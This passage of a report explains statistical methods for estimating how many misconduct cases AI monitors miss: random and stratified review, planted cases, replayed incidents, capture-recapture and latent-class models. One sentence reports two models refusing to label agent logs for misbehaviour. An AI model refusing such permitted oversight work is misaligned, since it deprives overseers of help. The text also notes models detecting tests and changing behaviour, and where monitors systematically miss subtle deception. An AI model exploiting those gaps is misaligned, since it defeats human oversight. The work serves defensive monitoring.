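| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If a monitor's true detection rate is d, it detects ten out of ten samples with probability d¹⁰. This is 5% when d is 74%, so a perfect score shows only that the rate is above 74%, with 95% one-sided confidence. To show that the rate is above 90%, the monitor would have to detect 29 out of 29, and to show that it is above 99%, 299 out of 299. The same formula gives the minimum number of harmless samples for false positive rates of 10% and 1%, so those numbers are also 29 and 299.

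Small samples also make it hard to tell which of two monitors is better. If one monitor detects eight of ten cases and another detects all ten, this is only weak evidence that the second is better, because they disagreed on just two cases. When two equally good monitors disagree twice, there is a 50% chance that both disagreements favour the same one.

The intervals account for chance alone and, like the guarantees for thresholds, assume that the cases are independent.

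### Random review of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to find misses is to check a random sample of the conversations the monitor didn't flag. OpenAI sends 5% of its unflagged traffic for further review. In the running example, that would mean about 49,500 reviews a day. The monitor misses two bad conversations a day, so the sample would contain one missed conversation every ten days on average.

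People could not read that many conversations, but an AI reviewer could. However, if it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless conversations, the random sample alone would produce 99 false alerts a day, almost the entire budget of 100. People would read nearly 1,000 false alerts for each missed case they found.

Finding no missed cases becomes informative only slowly. After one day without finding any, the operator can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 60 a day. It detects eight a day, so its detection rate could still be as low as 12%. After 30 days without finding any, the limit falls to two misses a day, which puts the detection rate above 80%.

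The operator can also get a usable estimate by sampling for long enough to find some misses. In a year, the sample would contain about 36 of the 730 missed conversations. Because that number varies randomly, the estimated detection rate could still fall anywhere from about 75% to 86%. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model and its monitor, so the estimate would be out of date.

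Random review works much better for common misconduct. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor misses 200 bad conversations a day, and a 5% daily sample would contain ten of them. A few weeks of review would be enough for a good estimate.

All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises the misses. If a probe and an AI reviewer both overlook the same kind of deception, a random review will wrongly class those conversations as harmless and overestimate the detection rate. Some models may also refuse to do the review. When Hall and Thompson asked Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 to label agent logs for misbehaviour, both refused, though different instructions might have worked.

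### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

In a random sample, most of the reviewed conversations are ones that the monitor scored very low, where misses should be rare. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 57,000 harmless conversations a day score between 1.5 and the threshold of 2.33. This band holds only 6% of unflagged traffic but, on average, 1.5 of the two missed conversations. An operator can therefore find more misses with the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of this band than of lower-scoring conversations.

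The operator then has to weight the results. If reviewers check a quarter of the band, each miss they find there stands for four. If they check 3.8% of the remaining traffic, each miss they find there stands for about 26:

estimated misses = (misses found in the band / 0.25) + (misses found elsewhere / 0.038)

Over 100 days, this sample would contain about 40 missed conversations, compared with ten in a uniform 5% sample. Without the weights, the operator would treat the sample as uniform and estimate that the monitor had missed almost 800 conversations, when it had missed 200.

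The table compares three ways of allocating about 49,500 reviews a day for 100 days. The correct value is 200, and the last column shows the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Share checked just below the threshold | Share checked elsewhere | Missed cases in the sample | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10 | 62 |
| 25% | 3.8% | 40 | 41 |
| 70% | 1% | 107 | 69 |

Checking 70% of the band finds by far the most missed cases but gives the worst estimate. Each miss found elsewhere counts as 100 in the estimate, so the total depends heavily on whether reviewers find none, one or two of them. This design might suit an operator who wants examples for retraining a probe, but spreading the reviews more evenly gives a better estimate of the detection rate.

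Missed detections may also score lower than the bell curves predict. If a probe can't detect a certain harm at all, conversations containing it score like ordinary traffic, and more than 90% of them fall below the band. The operator must therefore keep checking some low-scoring conversations, because reviewing only the band would miss most of the failures they least expect.

The operator can also use the results of other monitors to choose which conversations to sample. Suppose three monitors look for the same behaviour, their errors are independent, and the system alerts when two of them fire. It misses about one bad conversation a day. Over 90% of those misses are among the about 29,000 conversations that exactly one monitor flagged, which make up 3% of the traffic. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to apply the Begg and Greenes correction to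 three screening tests, using the results of all three to estimate how many unchecked people have the condition. If the monitors' misses are correlated, more of the missed conversations will be among those that no monitor flagged, so the operator needs to sample that group too.

### Planting known bad conversations

An operator can create rare cases instead of searching for them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that many airports test their baggage screening officers this way, using threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded images of dangerous items into the X-ray images of real bags. The airport knows which X-ray images contain an inserted item, so it can count how many the officers miss.

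An AI company could similarly plant bad conversations in its traffic. Planting five a day would give 100 in under three weeks, enough to narrow the interval around an 80% detection rate to 71–87%. Conversations planted before the first monitor would test the whole system, including the human reviewers, while those planted directly in the review queue would test only the reviewers. By using both kinds, the company could tell whether a poor result came from the monitors or the reviewers.

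The main weakness is that planted cases may differ from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who notices an odd edge around a planted bomb may catch it without being any better at finding real bombs. Similarly, if planted conversations have an unusual style, a probe could detect them by that style without being any better at detecting real cases.

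It is also hard to make planted cases as difficult to detect as real ones. In baggage screening, an item's angle and the objects that cover it strongly affect whether officers notice it, so the measured detection rate depends on which images the airport chooses. A developer also chooses which conversations to plant, and nobody knows how subtle the real ones are. Reporting separate detection rates for blatant and subtle cases would be more informative than giving one average.

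Planted cases for an internal-state monitor must also get the monitored model to produce the right activations. A transcript of another model's lie may not create the same internal state as a lie the monitored model chooses to tell. If the developer instead sets up a situation that tempts the model to lie, the model may notice the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both this awareness of being tested and whether test results apply to real use.

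Planting many cases can change how well reviewers do. In the running example, when two independent monitors must agree, about 6% of the alerts are real. Adding 20 planted conversations a day raises the share of bad cases in the queue to 21%. The visual search experiments found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers would probably do better during the test than before it. An operator who plants cases for one week could overestimate performance for the rest of the year. Planting them permanently avoids this mismatch and may also help reviewers catch real cases.

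### Replaying recorded incidents

Recorded incidents have the advantage of being real. OpenAI ran its monitoring system on past incidents and reports that the system rated 79.6% of them urgent and flagged 91.4% at some level. The smallest number of incidents that gives both percentages is 93, with 74 rated urgent and 85 flagged. If that was the total, the exact 95% intervals are 70% to 87% for urgent ratings and 84% to 96% for flags at any level.

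Either of the two figures could be the detection rate, depending on what happens to the 11 incidents that were flagged but not rated urgent. If people read such alerts a week later, they can still investigate the incident but may be too late to stop an agent. The other eight incidents would have raised no alert.

These results are better evidence than a test on invented cases, but they probably overstate how much current misconduct the system would detect. Somebody had to discover each incident before OpenAI could record it, and blatant incidents are easier to discover. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes the same problem in medicine, where it is called spectrum bias. Studies that recruit people already known to be sick tend to include clearer cases than a doctor would see in practice, which are easier for a test to detect.

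The size of the bias depends on how many subtle incidents stay hidden. Suppose half of all incidents are blatant and half are subtle, and a monitor detects 95% of the blatant ones and 65% of the subtle ones. Its true detection rate is 80%. If the company eventually learns of 90% of the blatant incidents but only 30% of the subtle ones, three-quarters of its recorded incidents are blatant. Replaying those records through the monitor would give an estimated detection rate of about 88%.

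The bias is worse if similar monitors found the incidents, since the new monitor will probably flag what the old ones flagged. A developer may also have used past incidents to improve the monitor, in which case the test partly measures how well it fits those incidents. Incidents found in other ways, such as through a user's complaint, make a fairer test.

Security teams have the same difficulty. The supercomputing centre's monitor detected seven of 11 known attacks, a rate of 64%, with an interval from 31% to 89%. If the centre had had no other way to learn of the four missed attacks, its monitor would have appeared to detect every attack.

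### Using the overlap between two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many bad conversations two monitors both missed.

Suppose reviewers check all the alerts from two monitors and find that each caught six bad conversations, four of which were the same. The second monitor caught four of the first one's six, or two-thirds. If the monitors' detections are independent, the second should also have caught two-thirds of all the bad conversations. It caught six, so there were nine in total:

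estimated total = (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both = (6 × 6) / 4 = 9

Together the monitors found eight different conversations, so the estimate is that both missed one. This is rough, because the estimated total would have been 12 with three shared conversations and about seven with five.

The larger problem is that the monitors' detections may be correlated. If both monitors tend to catch the blatant cases and miss the subtle ones, their catches overlap more than those of independent monitors would, which makes the estimated total too small. Suppose two monitors each detect eight of ten bad conversations a day, with a correlation of 0.5 between their detections. On average they both catch 7.2, so the formula gives a total of 8 × 8 / 7.2, or 8.89. Together they find 8.8, so the operator would conclude that they miss about one bad conversation every 11 days, when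 they actually miss 1.2 every day.

The formula leaves out any harm that neither monitor can detect, so ten more undetectable conversations a day would not change the estimate. The formula also leaves out bad conversations that reviewers fail to recognise.

Capture-recapture is still useful when it gives a high estimate. When correlation is positive, the estimated total is too low apart from random variation, so a high estimate is a good reason to think that the monitors miss a lot. A low estimate provides little reassurance. The method works best with two very different sources, such as a probe and user complaints, as long as both can find the same kinds of misconduct. Two monitors for different harms would share almost no catches, so the formula would give a total that is far too high.

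### Latent-class models

Capture-recapture requires reviewers to decide which alerts are real, but latent-class models are meant to work without verified cases. These models treat each conversation's true status as a hidden (latent) variable and estimate the error rates and base rates that would explain how often the monitors agree.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations in which the disease is not equally common. For population i, with base rate bᵢ, independent errors would give

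chance that both tests are positive = bᵢ × d₁ × d₂ + (1 − bᵢ) × f₁ × f₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the tests' detection rates and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. Similar equations give the chance that only the first test is positive and the chance that only the second is. Each population therefore supplies three equations, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two detection rates, two false positive rates and two base rates. With only one population, there would be three equations for five unknowns, and many different answers would fit the data equally well. A third test also solves this problem, because three tests in one population give seven equations for seven unknowns.

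*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the assumptions behind Hui and Walter's method. Each test must have the same detection rate and false positive rate in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent of each other among the sick and among the healthy. An AI company could easily find two populations with different base rates, such as coding agents and ordinary chats. But a probe's false positive rate often changes with the traffic, which violates the assumption of equal error rates.

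The assumption that monitors make errors independently is at least as doubtful. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, by Torrance-Rynard and Walter, also examines shared errors. A latent-class model is fitted without knowing the true states, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If two of three monitors make the same mistakes, both look better than they are, and the third can look worse because it disagrees with them.

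When misconduct is rare, the method is extremely sensitive to shared false alarms. With two independent monitors in the running example, about 106 conversations a day set off both, and 100 of those are harmless. A correlation of just 0.01 between the monitors' false alarms would raise the total to about 205. An operator who knew each monitor's error rates but assumed their false alarms were independent would attribute the extra 99 to misconduct and estimate 165 bad conversations a day instead of the actual ten.

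At a base rate of 2%, the same correlation would add only about 150 to an estimate of 20,000, so shared false alarms would hardly matter. Shared misses would still be a problem, however common the misconduct is. If both monitors overlook the same subtle cases, the model can't distinguish those cases from harmless conversations and will overestimate both detection rates.
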